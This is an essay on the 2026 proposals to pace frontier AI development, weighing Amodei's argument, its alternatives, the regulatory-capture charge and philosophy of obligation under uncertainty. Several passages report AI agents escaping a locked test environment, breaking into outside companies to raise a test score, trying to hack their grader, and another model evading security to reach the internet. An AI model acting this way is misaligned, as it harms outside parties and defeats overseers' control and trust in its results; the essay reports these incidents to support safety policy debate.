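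On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

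The letter requires a weaker claim about necessity than a call to slow down would. Its signers can argue that slowing down may become necessary, that the tools for doing it will take a long time to build, and that a government that waits until the need is obvious will be too late. Ships carry lifeboats for the same reason, though they rarely use them. Even someone who thinks a slowdown now would be a mistake can accept this argument, if the tools don't cost too much or invite abuse.

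In September, Amodei said "We must slow the pace", but he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world, and he compares studying them for signs of deception to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In June 2026, he still concentrated on other measures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) lists compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block unsafe releases.

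Amodei gives two reasons for asking for more. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The other reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei adds that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group and that the swarm tried to hack the program grading it.

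### The argument in six lines

In November Amodei extended the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Set out in the six-part form, the two essays together argue as follows:

1. **Forecast.** AI increasingly helps to build better AI, so capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Misaligned systems could then do catastrophic damage, perhaps within a year.
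2. **End.** Companies and governments must make this risk very small, while still getting AI's benefits and without letting authoritarian states build advanced AI first.
3. **Necessity premise.** They can't do this unless companies improve capabilities more slowly, because safety work needs time to keep up.
4. **Able agent.** AI companies in democracies can slow down together if governments help.
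5. **No weightier reason against it.** Progress would still seem fast, and a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead.
6. **Therefore** they must slow down.

Amodei never quite states the second line as a duty. He writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small", and leaves readers to add that developers must do so. Few would object to that addition, but the end has three parts (safety, the benefits and the lead), and they can conflict. The more delay safety requires, the harder it becomes to protect the benefits and the lead.

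The forecast has some support from outside Anthropic. OpenAI had no obvious reason to embarrass itself by disclosing the break-ins. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, and that Anthropic says it has reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. The inference from these facts to catastrophe is less secure. Amodei acknowledges that the July incident did minimal economic damage and hurt nobody. He worries about a swarm with greater capabilities and similar misalignment. That assumes developers won't have corrected much of the misalignment by the time the capabilities arrive, and whether they will is part of the dispute.

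The necessity premise explains why Amodei no longer thinks testing and audits are enough. A test can reveal that a model deceives its users, but researchers then have to find out why and train the next model differently. If a more capable model arrives every few months, they may still be studying the last one, and safeguards may fall further behind capabilities. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

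### What he presents as necessary and what as prudent

The September essay sets out three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Part 2 outlines legislation based on these steps. The legislation would require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as testing by the government or organizations it licenses. It would also include the embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on self-improvement, and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole.

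Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. In Anthropic's trial of the idea, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, so the limit can give safety research a head start as well as slow capabilities work.

In September, Amodei considered two methods of pacing the frontier more generally. One would limit the computing power that companies devote to capabilities research. The other would block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Parekh explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer rather than only for going slower. Parekh also observes that thresholds and compulsory testing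 together come close to a license to train.

Amodei's language becomes weaker as the proposals become more specific:

| Proposal | How Amodei puts it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Improve capabilities more slowly | "must" | Necessary |
| Draw a line short of AI building its successors unaided | "What we need" | Necessary |
| Put all five elements into law | Effective legislation "should" have at least these | A minimum for a good law |
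| Start with a wait of 60 to 90 days | "promising" | Prudent |
| Wait 14 days at Anthropic now | "an experiment" | Prudent |

This wording is appropriate if the argument has the same structure as the hut example. Even if slowing down is necessary, a legislature still has to choose how to do it, and it could choose limits on computing power over a 75-day wait without ignoring the argument. On the day Part 2 appeared, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach, with shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Parekh notes that they named no waiting period and no role for the government.

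### Whether anything else would do

If capabilities are growing faster than safeguards, the obvious alternative to slowing down is to speed up the safeguards by spending more on safety. Anthropic is already trying this. Constantin reports that it moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others. Amodei replies that investment alone is no longer enough. He has a good reason, since researchers can't study how a model behaves until it exists, and some studies take months however many people work on them. But AI systems may also speed up safety research, and nobody has measured how much faster it could go with extra money and AI assistance. Spending probably can't replace a slowdown if the forecast of very rapid self-improvement is right, but it might be enough if self-improvement turns out to be gradual.

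Rules that apply only when companies release a model to the public would interfere less with research. They can prevent much misuse, because criminals mostly can't misuse a model they can't reach, although a thief could still steal an unreleased one. They do little to prevent loss of control, which can happen before release. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, before any release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training in September after another internal model got around security measures and reached the internet. These incidents are strong evidence that rules on release are not enough, but they don't show that companies must slow down, since stricter containment and testing inside the companies is another option.

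Some people would rely on the courts, which can make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei wants to keep this liability but says it can't ensure safety by itself. That seems right for the worst cases, because a company can't pay damages that exceed the value of everything it owns, and people who have been killed can't be compensated.

Another alternative is to make society better able to withstand AI's failures and misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favor a broad set of defenses centered on resilience, with alignment as only one part. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how quickly people and organizations change than by how quickly capabilities improve. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to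 a new species.

If they are right, society has more time than Amodei fears, and much of the work is repairing institutions. But organizational delay protects people better against some dangers than others. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI system gains five years to prepare for that system's mistakes, but a botnet can attack the hospital whether or not it has adopted AI. Resilience against a botnet means secure software, backups and ways to run a hospital or a power grid without the network, all of which take time to prepare. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Altman told a podcast that society may need time to "harden" around new capabilities, and gave this as a reason for pacing. Resilience could therefore make a slowdown unnecessary where society can repair the damage,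 but where it can't, resilience looks more like one of the things a slowdown would make time for.

A full halt is a stricter alternative. Amodei rejects it as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because of AI's benefits, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks developers have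 to stop, and compares them to people driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 would have been fairer.

Amodei and his critics agree that companies must not continue at their present speed. Someone who wants a halt can accept this and still object that Amodei has chosen too generous an end or too weak a means. His conclusion that companies should slow down and keep building also requires the premise that they can build safely at the slower speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this premise more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair to the opening of Part 2, which describes how much the risk depends on developers' choices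 but doesn't show that the best choices would make it very small.

Amodei's measures would also produce less delay than he wants, by Lifland's estimates. In September, Amodei spoke of an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Lifland expects to delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days. He calls his figures very uncertain and thinks the last one is slightly too low. The delays from the waiting period would have to be several times longer than he estimates for it alone to add a year.

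Amodei could reply that a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially and that capability thresholds would add further delay. He presents Anthropic's wait as only a small first step. So the estimates don't refute his claim that slowing is necessary, but they do suggest that a legislature would not achieve its aim by enacting only the 60-to-90-day wait.

On this evidence, the broad premise that companies must slow down somehow is plausible, but it depends on two conditions. AI self-improvement has to be fast enough to outpace even well-funded safety work, and the threatened damage has to be too great for society to absorb and repair. Anyone who accepts both has good grounds for accepting the premise. No comparable argument shows that the particular waiting period is necessary, and Amodei doesn't claim that it is.

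### The charge of regulatory capture

In a December 2026 Axios column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term originally described an agency that ends up serving the industry it oversees. Critics also use it for rules that established companies want because the rules would burden their competitors. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the AI companies may want regulation to cement their position and keep newcomers out.

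Sacks had made a similar accusation in September, when he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to AI risk, was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, shares the suspicion but rejects the term "regulatory capture", arguing that the companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them.

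Even if the charge is true and Amodei wants these rules because they would make Anthropic richer, his motive doesn't affect whether his conclusion follows from his premises, and it doesn't make any premise false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when a city requires them, but the city may still be right to require them. Rejecting an argument because of who offers it is the *ad hominem* fallacy.

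A speaker's interest does matter when other people have to take a premise on trust, because they then need to ask whether the speaker would have said it even if it were false. Outsiders can check Amodei's premise that OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, because the victims were outside OpenAI. They find it much harder to check his premises about how fast AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, or how close its researchers are to controlling the results. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's published reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators would help, provided that they can publish what they find, since the public could then rely on their word instead of the company's.

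Self-interest could also influence which policy a company calls necessary. Capability thresholds and limits on computing power would both slow AI down, but thresholds would favor companies that are good at showing that their models are safe, and Anthropic considers itself one of them. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small newcomers would be exempt until they caught up. They would then face costs that an established company can more easily afford. A legislator who suspects regulatory capture should therefore look hardest at the details, where several means would serve the same end and a company can favor the one that suits it.

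The evidence about Amodei's motives is mixed. He writes that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that only wanted to slow its competitors would have no reason to delay itself first. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The political scientist David Karpf doubts that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can be aligned, and points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's worries hadn't led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also objected that bank examiners, on whom Amodei modeled the embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can punish the banks. Part 2 partly meets that objection by asking for a government power to block both training and release.

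People who oppose the rules have interests too. Jensen Huang, who disagreed with Amodei's September proposal, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that a limit on computing power would make less valuable. Each man's interest is a reason to check his claims, Huang's about the drawbacks of slowing down and Amodei's about the dangers of going fast.

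## What is required when the facts are uncertain

Like most arguments about what society must do about AI, Amodei's argument for slowing it down starts from a forecast that may be false. Governments and companies have to act before they know whether the forecast is true. Whether it can support a requirement depends on whether people must do what would in fact be best or what is best given their evidence.

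### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, describes a doctor whose patient will soon die without treatment. She studies the evidence and concludes that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him. The evidence is misleading. In fact B is the cure and A is fatal. There are three ways to understand the question of what she ought to do:

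- Her *fact-relative* obligation depends on all the facts, including those she has no way of knowing. She ought to give B.
- Her *evidence-relative* obligation depends on the evidence available to her. She ought to give A.
- Her *belief-relative* obligation depends on what she actually believes. That also favors A, but if she had ignored the evidence and trusted a hunch about B, it would favor B.

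An obvious drawback of the belief-relative version, as Kiesewetter points out, is that people could escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth, however strong their evidence for it. An AI developer who didn't read the safety reports would have fewer duties than one who did. For policy, then, the serious choice is whether obligations depend on the facts or on the evidence.

The choice between judging by the facts and judging by the evidence affects how people see decisions afterward. Suppose a company launches an AI system when the evidence gives a one-in-ten chance that it will kill millions of people, and it harms nobody. The launch may have been the best option relative to the facts but very wrong relative to the evidence, just as it is wrong to drive home drunk even if one arrives safely.

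### The doctor and the miners

Frank Jackson published a harder case in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint and has three drugs. Drug A will relieve the condition without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should give drug A. Yet she knows that drug A isn't the best choice on the facts, because one of the other two would cure John completely. Unlike the doctor in the first case, who was misled, Jill isn't mistaken about anything.

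Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, assigns values to the outcomes in a version of the case with a more serious disease. A complete cure is worth +100, death −100, the safe treatment +75 and no treatment −50. If each of the risky drugs is equally likely to be the cure, the expected value of giving either is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 75 for the safe treatment. Giving a risky drug would have the higher expected value only if Jill were more than 87.5% sure it was the cure.

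The case also counts against the rule that one ought to do whatever is most likely to be best. Drug A has no chance of being best and each of the others has a 50% chance, so the rule favors them over A. But the rule doesn't account for how bad the outcome will be if the choice isn't the best one.

Donald Regan described a case with the same structure in 1980. *The miners paradox* presents the best-known version, as Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane told it in 2010. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block one, all the water goes into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and the lowest miner drowns.

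| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected deaths at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0 die | 10 die | 5 |
| Block B | 10 die | 0 die | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 dies | 1 dies | 1 |

Shaffer stipulates that the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. The rescuers should then block neither, although one miner is certain to die who would have lived if they had blocked the right shaft. Blocking shaft A would reduce the expected number of deaths only if the rescuers were more than 90% sure that the miners were in it.

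*The Miner Puzzle* (Pruss, 2011) explains why philosophers of language find this case troubling. The miners are in A or in B. If they are in A, we should block A. If they are in B, we should block B. It seems to follow that we should block one of the shafts, but we should block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane concluded that *modus ponens*, the rule that "q" follows from "p" and "if p, then q", can fail for sentences like these. A less drastic explanation is that "should" changes meaning. The two "if" sentences are true relative to the facts, and "we should block neither" is true relative to the evidence.

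Someone could make the same mistake about AI. They might argue that if advanced AI is safe, we shouldn't delay it, because people will die waiting for its benefits, and if it is unsafe, we shouldn't delay it either, because we should ban it. They would conclude that we shouldn't delay it. Both premises may be true about what we should do given the facts, but it doesn't follow that we shouldn't delay AI given our evidence, just as it doesn't follow that the rescuers should block a shaft.

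### Whether obligation depends on the facts or the evidence

Some philosophers still think that obligation depends on the facts. Graham gives a qualified defense of this view, which he calls objectivism, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his main example, Gomez has lost her wallet and Chen can help her look for it by switching on a light. Chen has no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. According to objectivism, it is wrong for Chen to flip the switch, but she isn't to blame if she does. Similarly, someone who leaves a cloakroom with another person's identical jacket violates the owner's rights without being at fault. Chen would even deserve blame for *not* flipping the switch, since as far as she knows she would only be refusing to help.

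The main objection to objectivism is that it gives people no guidance when they need it. Kiesewetter argues that the problem is worse than that. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, and Jill knows that giving drug A is not what she objectively ought to do. If she were rational and accepted objectivism, she would have to rule out drug A and take a 50% risk of killing John to cure a minor complaint.

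Graham replies with an analogy. Someone who cares only about their own well-being, and thinks it consists of pleasure, can work out how much pleasure each outcome would bring and then use a sensible decision theory to choose under uncertainty. Their theory of well-being is only about the facts, but it still helps them choose. An objectivist doctor can likewise combine her moral theory with a decision theory and give drug A.

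This answers the charge that objectivism is useless, but it also gives the critics much of what they want. The doctor, Jill, finds out what to do by applying the decision theory to her evidence. Graham would say that drug A is the reasonable choice but not the obligatory one. This difference matters little for policy, because objectivists agree that Jill would deserve blame if she gambled. A minister who gambled with the public's lives would also deserve blame, even if the gamble succeeded.

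Michael Zimmerman holds that people ought to do what is *prospectively* best, meaning the best bet given their evidence and the values at stake. He argues that a conscientious person never knowingly does wrong, and that a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug A, knowing that it isn't in fact the best treatment. He concludes that giving it can't be wrong, so objectivism is false.

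Feldman objects to the strategy of turning to expected value on the grounds that it is supposed to be easier to apply. He found at least 24,000 prescription drugs listed on an American website. Counting doses and combinations, a real person in Jill's position would have millions of options, each with thousands of possible outcomes, and couldn't write down a value and a probability for every one. But an evidence-relative obligation needn't depend on anyone doing the full calculation. Jill can see that the gamble is bad without listing every drug. Feldman's objection is more serious for AI, where people disagree about what the options are and nobody can put a precise number on the danger.

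Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, agrees with Zimmerman that obligation depends on evidence, but raises a problem about advice. Suppose Jill's colleague Jack knows that drug C is the cure. She asks him what she ought to do, and he answers, "You ought to give C." His answer seems true. But if her obligation depends on the evidence she has when she asks, she ought to give A, and his answer is false. Zimmerman responds that Jill is really asking what she would be obliged to do if she and Jack both did everything they ought to in the meantime. Kiesewetter replies by imagining that Jack only shrugs. Because Jack ought to have told her, Zimmerman's reading implies that the right answer to her question is still B or C, when she plainly ought to give A.

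On Kiesewetter's view, what Jill ought to do later depends on the evidence she would have by then if she did what she ought to do in the meantime, which includes asking Jack. If he tells her about drug C, she ought to give C, and his advice was true. If he refuses, she ought to give A.

The main objection is that Jack could then hide his knowledge that C is the cure and truthfully say, "You ought to give A." Kiesewetter accepts this. He thinks the remark is misleading rather than false, because people assume that advice draws on the best information the adviser could share. Many people will still hear the remark as plainly false, but that seems a smaller problem than having to tell Jill that she ought to have gambled.

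Kiesewetter's version fits AI policy well because some parties have evidence that others lack. A company may have test results that a government has never seen. If the government can demand those results before it decides, it can't excuse a bad decision by saying it didn't have them. A company that withholds them is in Jack's position, and it can't defend itself by saying that the government acted reasonably on what it knew.

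### How probable a wrong must be

Expected value suits *consequentialists*, who judge acts by their results. Non-consequentialists think some acts, such as killing an innocent person to save several others, are wrong even when they would have the best results. They need to say what follows when an act only *might* be wrong in this way.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this question in 2006, in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty". In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. You aren't sure whether he means to kill them or is innocent. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them, but if he is innocent, the absolutist says that nobody may shoot him, however many people will die.

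An absolutist could forbid the shot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent, but the same rule would forbid courts from punishing anyone, since any conviction might be mistaken. The natural alternative is a threshold, such as forbidding the shot only if the chance that the skier is innocent is above 10%. Now suppose two skiers are each about to start a separate avalanche, and each has an 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the rule also seems to forbid taking both shots.

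Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that non-consequentialists care about individuals, so the threshold should protect each person separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8% chance of dying innocent, so both shots are allowed. This is a good reply for the skiers but less help in setting a threshold for AI. Suppose nobody may launch a system with more than a 1% chance of killing everyone, and companies launch ten systems that each have an independent 0.8% chance. The same people face all ten risks, which combine to about 7.7%. A threshold meant to protect each person would have to cover the whole series. The draft treaty's premise that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable is also a threshold, so its supporters need to say which launches to count together, and over how many years.

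Seth Lazar rejects thresholds in "In Dubious Battle" (2018), partly because a fixed probability ignores how much good the risky act would do. He is more hopeful about fitting non-consequentialist ethics into decision theory, so that a possible wrong counts against an act in proportion to its seriousness and its probability. Suppose that killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to prevent fifty deaths. An 8% chance of killing an innocent person then counts as four deaths, fewer than the ten the shot would prevent, so the shot is permissible. Above 20%, it would not be. Firing at both skiers counts as eight deaths against twenty prevented, so that is permissible too, and the contradiction disappears. However, somebody has to defend a number like fifty. Absolutists can't accept any such number, because a large enough benefit would then justify killing someone known to be innocent.

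### When delay is required though it is never best

By the same reasoning, delaying an AI system could be required even though delay is certain not to be the best option, whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose a government must decide what to do about a powerful new system that is either safe or unsafe. The values below are invented, and people with different moral theories would choose different ones.

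| Option | System is safe | System is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +100 | −1,000 |
| Delay and test | +80 | −20 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

If the system is safe, delay loses 20 because some people die waiting for its benefits. If it is unsafe, the tests reveal the fault 99% of the time, and the developers scrap the system. The remaining 1% chance of disaster adds an expected loss of 10, and the wasted work adds another 10. So delay is not the best choice in either case, because launching is best if the system is safe and never building it is best if it is unsafe.

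Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence, that the system is unsafe. Then the expected values are:

- launch: 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* = 100 − 1,100*q*
- delay: 80(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 80 − 100*q*
- never: 0

Launching beats delay if *q* is below 2%, and never building beats delay if *q* is above 80%. Delay has the highest expected value in between. At 10%, launching has an expected value of −10 and delay has one of 70. Launching would still *probably* be best, since the system is 90% likely to be safe, but as with Jill's drugs, that isn't enough to make it the right choice.

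Changing one number at a time can reverse the result:

| Change from the 10% case | Launch | Delay | Never | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 70 | 0 | Delay |
| Chance of "unsafe" is 1% | 89 | 79 | 0 | Launch |
| Chance of "unsafe" is 90% | −890 | −10 | 0 | Never |
| A disaster costs 100 instead of 1,000 | 80 | 71 | 0 | Launch |
| The tests never find the fault | −10 | −29 | 0 | Never |

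The fourth row describes a disaster that society can repair, which is roughly what people who favor resilience expect. In the fifth row delay is worse than launching, because the government pays for useless tests and faces the same disaster later. At a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, delay beats never building it only if the tests would find a fault more than 29% of the time. People who argue for delay therefore have to defend claims about both the danger and what researchers would learn during the delay.

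The table shows which option is best on the evidence, and on Zimmerman's view the government must choose that option. A rule that forbids any option with more than a 1% chance of disaster gives a different result. At *q* = 10%, it forbids launching but permits both never building and delaying, since delay carries only a 0.1% chance of disaster. Delay is then recommended but not required.

### When nobody can name the probability

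A single value for *q* suggests more knowledge than anyone has. Many philosophers think that when evidence is thin, it supports only a range, which they call an *imprecise probability*. Suppose the evidence shows only that *q* is somewhere between 1% and 20%. At 1%, launching scores 89 and delay 79. At 20%, launching scores −120 and delay 60. Never building scores 0 throughout. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and they disagree:

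- *Take the midpoint.* At 10.5%, delay is best by a wide margin.
- *Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.* The lowest values are −120 for launching, 60 for delay and 0 for never building, so this rule also selects delay.
- *Keep the largest possible regret small.* Launching could fall short of the best option by 180, never building by 89 and delay by only 10. Delay wins again.
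- *Permit any option that is best at some probability in the range.* Launching is best below 2% and delay above it, so both are permissible.
- *Ignore the probabilities and avoid the worst outcome.* Never building is the only option that can't end in disaster. Some strong versions of the precautionary principle work like this.

The midpoint rule is easy to use, but it treats a range from 1% to 20% exactly like firm evidence for 10.5%. The second rule accounts for the uncertainty, but it gives great power to whoever sets the top of the range. If one alarming study raised the top to 90%, the rule would switch from delay to never building. The permissive rule avoids this problem, but it lets a government launch when the chance of disaster may be as high as 20%, merely because it may also be as low as 1%. But avoiding the worst outcome no matter what else is lost would rule out most medicine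 and all air travel.

Fortunately, one often doesn't have to choose a rule. If the whole range lies between 2% and 80%, delay has the highest expected value at every point in it, and the first four rules all select it. So an advocate of delay who accepts these values doesn't have to say how likely a disaster is, only that the chance is above 2% and below 80%. (Even this reasoning gives strange results when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but 2% isn't tiny.)

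Forecasters disagree about whether the risk is above or below roughly that line. In a 2022 tournament, the median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Extinction by 2100 isn't the same as a fault in one system, so neither figure can simply replace *q*. But with stakes like those in the table, a government that trusted the domain experts could reach the opposite conclusion from one that trusted the superforecasters.

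### How reliable the forecasts are

One way to decide whom to trust is to check whose earlier forecasts came true. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared AI predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but their forecasts were a good guide for readers who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months".

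Some of the misses were large. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

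Other forecasting records show less of a bias toward caution. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7%, but was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%.

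Todd's results are good evidence that people who dismissed fast progress as hype were wrong. They are weaker evidence that forecasters will keep guessing too low, because many of his misses have the same cause, the faster trend in AI progress since 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether this trend would last, and that his forecasts improved once he corrected for it.

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities also doesn't show that someone is good at forecasting catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that already had answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology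 and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The correlations between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. So the government can't use forecasters' accuracy so far to decide between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

Forecasters can extend a trend in test scores and find out within a year whether they were right, but nobody has a series of past AI catastrophes to extend. A forecast of catastrophe also has to assume, among other things, that the capable system will be misaligned and that the safeguards will fail. Even the step from capabilities to ordinary economic effects is uncertain. Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, even though they underestimated the test scores.

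Forecasts of capabilities still affect the estimate. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that dangerously capable AI will arrive by 2030, a 30% chance that it will then be misaligned, and a 30% chance that safeguards will then fail. The chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 5%. If they raise the first figure to 90% because of Todd's results, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 8%. But if the chance that safeguards fail is really 3%, the chance of catastrophe falls below 1%. Todd's evidence bears directly only on the first figure, although faster progress might also leave less time to reduce the other two.

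Forecasts of catastrophe can require caution even if they are unreliable. Jill must not gamble precisely because she doesn't know which drug is fatal. A company that launches a system is also relying on a forecast that the system is safe, and its record of successful predictions about superintelligence is no longer than its critics'.

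## Whether the best option is also the required one

Even if a government settles its disputes about forecasts and finds that one AI policy has the highest expected value, it doesn't follow that the government must adopt that policy. The calculation only ranks the options, so the argument needs a further premise that the government is required to choose the highest-ranked one.

One such premise is *maximizing consequentialism*, the view that people must always do whatever has the best expected results. If this view is right, showing that a policy has the best expected results is enough to show that it is required. But most philosophers don't accept the view, which also implies that most people with two healthy kidneys must give one to a stranger and that no act is supererogatory (good but not required).

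The argument also works with a weaker premise. Many non-consequentialists think people have *prerogatives*, or permissions to favor their own lives and projects over the greater good. They also think *side-constraints*, such as the prohibition on torture, hold even when breaking them would do more good. They can still agree that a prerogative lapses when enough is at stake. A man may normally spend Saturday in his garden instead of helping his neighbors, but not when a river is about to flood their houses. Whether the stakes in AI policy are high enough for prerogatives to lapse depends partly on how large a future could be lost.

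### How much is at stake

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. For his cautious figure, he assumed 10 billion people around each of the 10 trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. That makes 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

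Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being should put safety before speed, even though the argument so far seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view have to balance speed against safety, because people alive today may die while they wait. Bostrom tries to strike this balance in his 2026 model.

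Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks these numbers don't count against accelerating AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilization and perhaps settle the same stars. Barnett therefore weighs the danger to the 8 billion people alive now against what AI could do for them. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The ten-year delay would prevent 80 million expected deaths, which is one percent of 8 billion, but he thinks nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die during that decade.

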